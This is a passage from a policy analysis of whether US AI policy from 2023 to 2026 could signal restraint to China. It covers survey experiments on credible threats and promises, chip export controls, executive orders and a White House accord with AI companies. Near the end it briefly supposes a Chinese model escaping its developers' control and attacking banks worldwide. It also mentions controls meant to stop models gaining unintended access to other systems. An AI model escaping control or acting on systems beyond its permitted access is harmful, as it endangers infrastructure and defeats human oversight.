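The wording of the threats also mattered. When the cost to X was zero, all four versions described the same threat, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is too large to attribute to chance and is larger than the effect of a high sunk, installment or tied-hands cost. The ratings therefore don't reliably show which kind of cost works best, though they do show what happened when Quek raised each one.

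In earlier games, which Quek published in 2016, players who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment was a sign of their determination. But their opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw a payment.

All these results concern threats. Promises of restraint may be harder to make credible, because even a sincere government usually has to give up something it values, such as part of its arsenal, to show it means them.

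### A record of keeping agreements

A threat works only if it comes with a believable promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Someone who hears "one more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) studies what makes people believe such a promise.

In March 2018 the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It threatens to take "active measures" if Washington refuses and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another island group with Vietnam and had kept to the deal. The rest read that it had later pressed Vietnam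 for more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region.

Respondents judged how likely China was to keep challenging American forces even if the United States gave in, on a scale from 0 to 4 where higher numbers meant more trust in China's promise. The average was 1.72 among those who read that China had broken the Vietnam deal and 2.06 among those who read that it had kept it. The midpoint of 2 meant "as likely as not", so five years of good conduct moved the average respondent from mild doubt to roughly even odds. China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers, but a good record still made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand.

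Chinese military superiority lowered trust in the promise by 0.18 points and raised belief in the threat by 0.40. A record of restraint had almost no effect on belief in the threat. Cebul and colleagues conclude that a strong state needs to reassure its rivals, because its strength makes its promises harder to believe, and that it can do so without weakening its threats.

If Chinese officials reason the same way, they would trust American promises less as the American lead in AI grows. A record of restraint could partly make up for this, but the United States had little of one in January 2025. Order 14110 had set no limit for Washington to honour, and it had lasted less than 15 months, compared with five years for the imaginary deal with Vietnam.

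### The penalty for breaking a promise

The Chinese government that broke its word in this experiment also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to its aggression rather than its dishonesty. A later experiment separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in answers came from learning about the earlier commitment.

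When the country was China, that information lowered the share of people likely to believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. Average trust fell by 0.40 on a four-point scale. When the country was Japan, average trust fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share of believers could have been due to chance. Americans thus seem to lose more trust in a rival than in an ally after the same breach. If Chinese observers do likewise, a broken American promise would reduce trust in Washington more in Beijing than in London.

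The penalty for breaking the commitment was also narrow. Respondents who learned of the breach were no less willing to see their government work with China or Japan on shared problems. Chinese officials who no longer believe American promises might therefore still agree to talks about AI accidents.

The result applies only loosely to the revocation of Order 14110, because the order promised China almost nothing. Chinese readers would probably penalise the revocation only if they saw it as a breach, which could depend on how their own officials and newspapers described it.

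### When a successor breaks the promise

Experiments on audience costs have mostly tested a leader who breaks his own promise, and even those results conflict. Jack Levy and three colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Quek found a similar penalty in 2017, but two researchers who repeated Levy's test in a study published in 2023 did not. A president who drops the other party's policy after campaigning against it would probably face even less disapproval.

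Foreign observers might still blame the country rather than its leader. In 2018, Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth examined whether reputations belong to leaders or to states. According to Cebul and colleagues, the 2018 study found that a reputation is more likely to attach to a leader who has unusual influence over the policy concerned, but that some reputations outlast an administration. Its experiments concerned a reputation for standing firm in disputes, so the finding may not fully apply to restraint.

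Presidents have more control over executive orders than over almost any other kind of policy. On this account, Beijing should have attributed Order 14110 mainly to Biden and its revocation mainly to Trump. The order would then have done little to make Beijing trust Trump, and the revocation should do limited harm to Beijing's trust in a later president who wanted restraint.

But the United States could also get a reputation for reversing its AI policy whenever the other party wins. A new president would inherit that reputation, however sincere he was, because it would belong to the country. One reversal is weak evidence of such a pattern, although Chinese observers could also point to the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

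### Observers who already distrust the sender

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) also used the Iran deal, in two survey experiments on the American public. The experiments tested whether a signal's effect depends on what the recipient already believes. The people who changed their minds most after a costly signal were those who needed the least reassurance to begin with, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

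Kertzer and colleagues explain this as motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that suits their beliefs and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. The same split can arise among people who update their beliefs correctly but disagree about what a hostile government would do. Suppose two Chinese analysts both think a restrained American government would issue an order like Biden's 90 per cent of the time. One starts 50 per cent sure that Washington is restrained and thinks a competitive government would issue the order only 30 per cent of the time. The other starts 20 per cent sure and thinks a competitive government would issue it 80 per cent of the time, because he suspects that such orders are for show.

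By Bayes' rule, the order should raise the first analyst's belief from 50 to 75 per cent but the second's only from 20 to 22, widening the gap between them from 30 points to 53. These numbers are invented. If the sceptics in Beijing decide policy, an American signal could persuade many Chinese scholars without changing policy.

People may also react more strongly to hostile signals than to friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2021) reports that a representative sample of Americans took even a small mobilisation of troops as a sign of hostility, but did not take even a large withdrawal as a sign of goodwill. In the earlier calculations, which used invented numbers, Order 14110 and the race slogan moved Beijing's belief by about the same amount in opposite directions. An observer with the bias Kim found would give the slogan much more weight than the order. The bias may be weaker or stronger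 among Chinese officials, whom Kim did not study.

### From American volunteers to Chinese officials

Most of these participants were ordinary Americans. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that policymakers tend to be more patient and better at thinking through an opponent's next move. They argue that this should make officials pay more attention to promises about the future. They also got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Quek cites an experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon in which members of Israel's parliament responded to costly signals much as the public did. The legislators' responses also varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, which fits the findings on Iran.

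Respondents' nationality may matter more than their rank. Survey experiments in China, including those by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston and by Jessica Chen Weiss and Dafoe, measured how Chinese citizens judge their own government in a crisis, not whether they would believe an American president. The results help explain what might stop a Chinese leader from backing down.

The scenarios also differ from technology policy. In the island crisis, China makes a clear demand, and respondents learn for certain whether it kept its last agreement. Beijing would often have to work out for itself whether the United States was keeping a promise about AI. Effects measured minutes after people read a paragraph may also be larger than those that survive months of contrary news. However, a promise that a government kept for years could have more influence than one described in an experiment.

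### An experiment on American AI policy

None of the experiments above tested how Chinese readers interpret American AI policy. A direct test would first ask Chinese participants how much they trust the United States, since that may determine how they interpret what they read next. They would then read about an American president who signs an order on the largest AI models. Half would read that the order requires companies to report their training runs, as Biden's did. The other half would read that it forbids training above a certain size for as long as Chinese companies observe the same limit.

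An American election would follow, in which either the president wins again or a candidate from the other party wins after campaigning against the order. The winner then either keeps the order or cancels it. Without the versions in which the order survives, researchers could not separate the effect of the cancellation from the effect of a new president.

These choices produce eight versions. If 392 people read each version, or 3,136 in all, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) between two versions. They could not recruit that many Chinese officials or AI specialists, so each specialist would have to judge several versions. Some participants might give the answer they thought their government wanted, so anonymity is important.

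Participants would separately estimate how likely the new American government was to hold back from building a dangerous model if China also held back, and how long a future president's promise to hold back would last. Signalling theory predicts that when a new president cancels his predecessor's order, as he promised in his campaign, the first estimate should hardly change, because the campaign has already revealed what he wants. The second could fall sharply among participants who had expected such orders to outlast an election. If the first also fell sharply, that would suggest participants were treating an announced change of policy as new evidence of hostility.

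## What Washington did alongside the documents, 2023 to 2026

The volunteers in these experiments judged one signal at a time, but Beijing had received a much less friendly signal thirteen days before Order 14110. On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls on chips, tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

### Chip controls under Biden

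BIS had first restricted AI chips in October 2022. That rule covered powerful chips that could also pass data to one another quickly, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China versions with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering connection speed, and Nvidia could no longer sell those versions freely. BIS also required suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or anywhere in the world if the recipient was headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

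In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps on total computing power, and China remained shut out. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure used in Order 14110. But it did not limit training inside the United States, and developers could still let foreign customers use their models over the internet.

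Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS said it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations for 22 months without restricting any sales.

The Trump administration kept up pressure on China even as it dropped the rule. In the same month, the Commerce Department warned companies about using Ascend chips from the Chinese firm Huawei (Bishop, 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*). China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

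### Trump's changes of course on chips

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to be weak enough to sell in China under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale there. It lifted the ban in July, according to Global Times' *US official touts controversial chip deal as ‘model’* (2025). By August Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other industries.

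In December 2025 Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, this time for 25 per cent of the revenue. By BIS's measure, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. The government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it by May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In November it was still the most advanced chip that China could license, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

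Trump could change course this quickly because the 2018 law that authorizes the controls exempts BIS from most of the usual rule-making steps and court review. A president can therefore change an export control almost as easily as an executive order, even though it is a regulation. Both parties supported the chip controls, but Trump repeatedly traded parts of them for revenue or calmer relations.

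He then tightened them again. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries, and on 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule to close that route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. That is about the capacity of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

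BIS calculates these units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in AI training, 12 million units come to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a Chinese company would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Order 14110 required an American company to report a cluster only if its capacity was at least about 133 times those 12 million units, and did not require permission to use a cluster of any size.

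The November rule may not be secure either. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government. The law firm adds that BIS had previously advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to let it control such rentals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

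### Why chip controls restrain China and not the United States

When the United States blocks chip sales, its companies lose revenue. This loss is not a costly signal of restraint, because a competitive government would accept it more readily than a restrained one in exchange for a longer lead. Chip controls make China build less without limiting what the United States builds, deploys or uses.

The details of the November rule fit this pattern. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not to send them to companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting requirements. Five days after BIS announced the rule, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and urged communities at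 home to accept them. The government was also expanding its own computing through the Genesis Mission, a programme Trump launched in November 2025 to build an AI platform for science on the Energy Department's supercomputers.

A longer lead could let American developers slow down and test their models without falling behind, as supporters of the controls sometimes argue, but the controls don't require developers to use the time that way. A Chinese official would see the lead grow and have only Washington's word about how the United States intended to use it.

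Selling chips to China might reassure Beijing a little, even though it isn't restraint in building AI. A government seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to sell its rival the means of catching up. The revenue deals weaken this evidence because they give Washington another reason to sell. Bessent's remark in August 2025 that China was worried about Nvidia's chips becoming its standard also weakens it, because it suggests that he saw the sales partly as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent.

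### State laws that a president cannot revoke

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed his order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or the states repeal them.

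California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the larger ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois requires safety audits as well, and in autumn 2026 California created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

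These laws restored part of what Trump had cancelled in January 2025, with the same computing threshold. California's law is in one way more useful to a foreign observer than the private reports required under Biden, because companies must publish their risk plans and anyone in Beijing can read them.

But the state laws don't cap the size of models, and $1 million is little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. States also cannot tell the armed forces or intelligence agencies how to use AI, and China has most reason to fear those uses. The laws are durable evidence that American companies will have to disclose some of their risks, but they reveal little about what the federal government will do.

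Congress could replace them with a national law. Crowell & Moring report that it is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would call for internal risk management, strong corporate governance and outside evaluation. A statute would be more durable than an executive order, but Congress could also use it to override stricter state rules.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

By May 2026 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs. Bessent said the Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to fix the flaws, and that he expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. Officials were also drafting an executive order on such models, and some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new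 medicines.

The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony and then cancelled it on 21 May. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly said only "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, wanted it. Trump said he cancelled the signing to protect the American lead over China.

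Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a nearly identical order. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the final version cut this to 30. It kept the draft's opening praise for a country that refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies would use the results to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it. Developers of these "covered frontier models" could then choose to give the government early access. The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI.

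Trump ruled out going further by specifying that nothing in the order may authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. National Law Review (2026) calls the order the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models, but also reads the ban on licensing as a rejection of Biden's approach. However, Biden had required only reports, not licences.

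American critics disagreed about whether the order was voluntary in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans because companies could ignore it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and expected officials to use it to gain control over developers. If a company cannot realistically refuse an agency that may also be its customer or regulator, the order might delay the deployment of some models by up to a month.

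Beijing would find that delay hard to verify, because the tests and the threshold are classified. It might also see the early access as a threat, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. The order gives an agency that spies on China an early look at the best American hacking tools. A government could hold a model back from the public for 30 days and use it against a rival in the meantime.

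Even so, the order shows that American policy can change without an election. The president who revoked the reporting duty on his first day later invited the government to examine models before release, after one model had put American banks at risk. His position may not have changed much, since his Action Plan had already proposed voluntary tests of frontier models. But the cancelled ceremony suggests that the outcome was uncertain until the end, and a Chinese analyst who relied on the Action Plan alone could not have predicted it.

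### The accord, the new name and the task force

Trump preferred voluntary commitments again on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The one-page text commits them to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them gaining unintended access to other systems;
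- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord has a close precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. On legislation, it contains only a suggestion that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time".

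The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could create a legal problem. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If American courts treated a joint slowdown as a cartel, companies that wanted to slow down together might need Congress to protect them, and a president could not safely promise China that companies would slow down on their own.

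Trump signed the order renaming AI "super intelligence" (SI) on the same day. The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term, so it has no bearing on restraint. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter AI guardrails.

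On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other senior officials. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to their first deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). An outside auditor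 could eventually give Beijing better evidence than a company's own assurances, but only if it publishes its findings, and the reported milestones do not include publication.

### What the two governments agreed

Washington and Beijing had by then begun to make joint statements about AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in similar words. They were promising restraint in how they used AI, which was easy because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Neither could verify the other's promise, because neither could inspect the other's command system.

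Under Trump, the subject came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would draw up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and spread them to the world. The offer was to cooperate against third parties, and it depended on the American lead.

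Trump lowered expectations before the next summit, in Washington. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The following night the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

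The two governments described the September talks differently. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged both sides to draw on their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like a complaint about chip controls. He also wanted humans to keep control of AI and both countries to prevent its misuse.

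The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the same day the new chip rule took effect.

### The phrase "minimum guardrails"

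News coverage of the Shenzhen meeting soon included the claim that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as in the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase seems to come from an interview that Trump gave to NBC on 19 November. According to a Reuters report carried in Greek by HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, he said that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimum basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions.

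The phrase shortens a spoken remark by one of the two leaders, and its author declined to define it. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", again without giving details. KJZZ observed that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China.

China's published account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported on the day of the talks that, in the Chinese account, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

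The most specific claim came from Bessent on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then gives a narrower version, in which AI may not act on its own in "major" military operations. The narrower promise would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target without a human. Xi's call for human control fits both versions but does not commit China to either.

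| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Restraint promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Use |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Dialogue on risks and benefits, human control and no misuse | None specific |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails, undefined, and humans involved in major military operations | Coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control | Use, if Bessent's account is right |

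None of these statements limits the building of AI models or delays their deployment. They are also only political commitments.

### Self-protection or shared danger

One reading of this record is that Washington holds back only when American security is at stake. The June order appeared after a model had exposed weaknesses in American banks, and its tests cover hacking rather than all of AI's dangers. When Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, the United States has taken precautions it would want whatever China did, and used the talks to get China to take them too.

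A more hopeful reading is that the two countries now face some of the same dangers and are restraining themselves despite the talk of a race. A channel for reporting incidents is useful only if both sides use it. A government that thought only about winning might not want to share methods for testing models, since they would also help China make its own models safer. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and within eight weeks Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to promising joint guardrails.

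Much of the evidence fits both readings, because some dangers cross borders. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and attacked banks around the world, the United States would suffer too, so even a selfish American government would want China to test its models. The readings differ over AI that threatens China but not the United States, such as American tools for breaking into Chinese networks. A government moved by shared danger might accept limits on those tools in return for Chinese limits, but one that cared only about its own safety would keep the tools.

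Washington has not offered such limits. The human-involvement pledge comes closest, since it would restrict American forces as well as Chinese ones, but commanders have their own reasons to keep control of major operations. Self-protection therefore explains the record up to December 2026 better. The precautions may still have value for China. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 also served each side's own interests, and most of that restraint has lasted.

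Domestic politics, rather than either reading, may explain part of the change. Trump promised joint guardrails after Republicans had lost ground in the midterm elections and while he faced criticism over technology outages, for which he had replaced the White House's cyber director. Voters who want safer AI at home might welcome an agreement with China, but they might be just as happy with tougher chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling they would push for strict controls when the new Congress met in January. The election could therefore make Congress less willing to let China have chips, even if it makes Trump more willing to discuss guardrails.

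## What Chinese officials and scholars said

Before 2026, the Chinese scholars who commented publicly on American AI policy mostly explained it as a bid for dominance, under both Biden and Trump. The Foreign Ministry protested when Washington restricted Chinese companies but said much less when Washington changed the rules for American ones.

### Two orders in 2023

In August 2023, two months before Order 14110, Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded by midday in Beijing. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on President Biden’s Signing of Executive Order* (2023), a spokesperson said that China "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the restrictions and had protested formally to Washington.

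Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin held a press conference on each of the next two days. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2023* nor the ministry's transcript for 1 November contains a question or remark about the order. Reporters asked about Gaza, Myanmar and Canada's ban on WeChat on government phones.

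A spokesman mostly answers what reporters ask, so the silence partly reflects what interested them. But the August statement shows that the ministry comments promptly when an order hurts Chinese companies. The ministry also had a diplomatic reason to avoid a quarrel that week. Wang said on 1 November that the two countries had agreed to work towards a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco. On the same day, a Chinese vice minister was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where his delegation called for international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

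Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, interviewed two scholars for *Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (2023) and summed up Chinese observers' view of the new rules as "narrow-minded". Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences pointed to a White House phrase about countering adversaries' military use of AI. He contrasted the American vow to keep leading with China's rules on generative AI, which he said emphasised benefiting people and preventing risks.

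Liu Gang, an economist who directs an institute at Nankai University, said more mildly that both countries' rules were "just a form of general guidance" and that laws were needed to restrain the people who use AI.

Liu's comparison may help explain why the reporting duty attracted so little attention. Chinese companies needed official approval before releasing a large language model to the public, and Global Times counted 11 approved models by the end of August 2023. American developers needed no approval under Order 14110. A Chinese official used to approving models might have seen a duty to report test results as routine, though neither scholar made this argument.

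Four prominent Chinese scholars joined 20 other experts that autumn in calling for governments to register frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The four were the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. Yao and Zhang also helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists who wanted outside audits and an agreed set of "red lines", under which developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one.

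Order 14110 was a small step towards the registration they wanted. But they were making recommendations to governments in general, so their support for such measures does not show that they saw the order as American restraint. Wang Peng and Liu Gang did not describe the order as restraint either.

### Rules that a new president might drop

Eleven days before the 2024 election, Global Times' *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024) quoted unnamed Chinese observers as saying it was uncertain how Trump or Kamala Harris would handle Biden's AI policies. Biden had just signed his national security memorandum on AI, which set deadlines beyond the end of his term.

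The newspaper made this point only in its closing sentence and spent most of the article on what it called America's "hegemonic act" of securing a dominant position. Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, said the United States was setting rules for AI to get other countries to follow them and to increase its own influence.

An anonymous security expert in Beijing was more cynical about the memorandum's limits on how agencies could use AI. He said Biden's team believed that publishing rules would raise its moral standing and let it criticise others, while the United States was already using AI to collect intelligence. On this view, the published limits were not evidence of American restraint.

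Scholars later treated the revocation of Order 14110 as the start of a new policy. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes it as Trump's first step in dismantling the constraints Biden had left behind. By this account, Trump moved the focus from governing risk to promoting innovation. Another 2026 article by Fudan scholars describes Biden's framework as one of mandatory reporting, standard safety tests and broader risk governance.

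This is the closest any of these scholars came to treating Order 14110 as restraint, and they wrote it 17 months after Trump cancelled the order. They described a constraint on American companies. They did not suggest that Biden had offered China anything, or that Trump had broken a promise by cancelling the order.

### Xiao Qian on what Biden and Trump share

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave more weight to continuity. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) wrote that the Biden and Trump administrations both saw AI as a key technology for national security and economic competitiveness, and that both aimed to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition. She made these points in one sentence, without citing any of Biden's documents, and devoted the rest of the essay to how Trump meant to win.

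She first wrote that Trump's officials believed regulatory costs and delays were holding the country back. She found the Action Plan "more assertive and coercive" than the January order because it tied federal money to how lightly each state regulated AI. She saw this as a shift towards "permissionless innovation", which puts technological progress ahead of precaution.

The second difference was the effort to build data centres and the supply of electricity to run them. Xiao pointed to Stargate, a project announced on Trump's second day in office with $500 billion in investment pledges from companies including OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. She also cited Trump's goal of quadrupling American nuclear output in 25 years. Trump also wanted chips made in the United States, and she described the 100 per cent tariff he announced on imported chips as a way to force manufacturers to move there.

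Xiao also said that Trump's officials wanted a "try first" culture in industry because they thought large, established organisations were adopting AI too slowly. She noted the plan's proposals to give the armed forces a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and access to commercial cloud computing in a major conflict. She also mentioned the Defense Department's AI frameworks, which an American reader might have seen as a precaution, but she described their purpose as keeping AI development in line with national security objectives.

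Finally, she traced the policy to the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and oppose what they call woke culture. She named Sacks and Kratsios among its members in government, and Musk and Peter Thiel, a founder of the defence software company Palantir, among its outside influences. Xiao did not go this far, but if she is right, some of Trump's methods could change when his advisers do, even if every administration wants to win.

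She never mentioned Order 14110 or the reporting duty. She described the Biden-era constraints that Trump wanted to remove as diversity requirements and environmental rules for data centres. She also left out the plan's proposals to test frontier models for security risks and study how they work, so her readers would not have learned that Trump had kept any safety work.

The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025), which gives a non-Chinese view, also found continuity, mainly in infrastructure, research computing and export controls. But it listed the end of Biden's testing and reporting requirements among the major differences. Xiao may have thought these requirements too minor to include, or irrelevant to an essay about competition. She did not discuss whether American promises were reliable.

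### What Fudan scholars made of the June 2026 documents

By June 2026, some Chinese scholars were writing about American fears as well as ambitions. Five days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Yao Xu and three colleagues analysed it in Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026). They called the order a "limited but important security adjustment" within a policy that still favoured deregulation.

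They attributed the adjustment to the hacking abilities of new models, above all Anthropic's Mythos. About 50 organisations with early access to the model had reportedly found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month. The Fudan scholars warned that such figures came mainly from Anthropic and its partners and had received little independent checking, but argued that the reports had still changed how seriously Washington discussed the danger.

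They also saw how far Trump was willing to go. From the cancelled signing and the shorter period of early access in the final order, they concluded that the United States was "not willing to significantly slow the release of frontier models" to manage risk while it competed with China. (The scholars noted that Musk denied having lobbied Trump before the cancellation.)

The sharpest remark on inconsistency came from an American, the Democratic senator Mark Warner. The Fudan scholars quoted him as saying that the administration had belatedly recognised the need to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

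The other Fudan article, published on 24 June, covers the memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI that Trump signed on 5 June. The same document rescinded Biden's memorandum after a little over 19 months, which settled the question that Global Times' observers had raised before the election.

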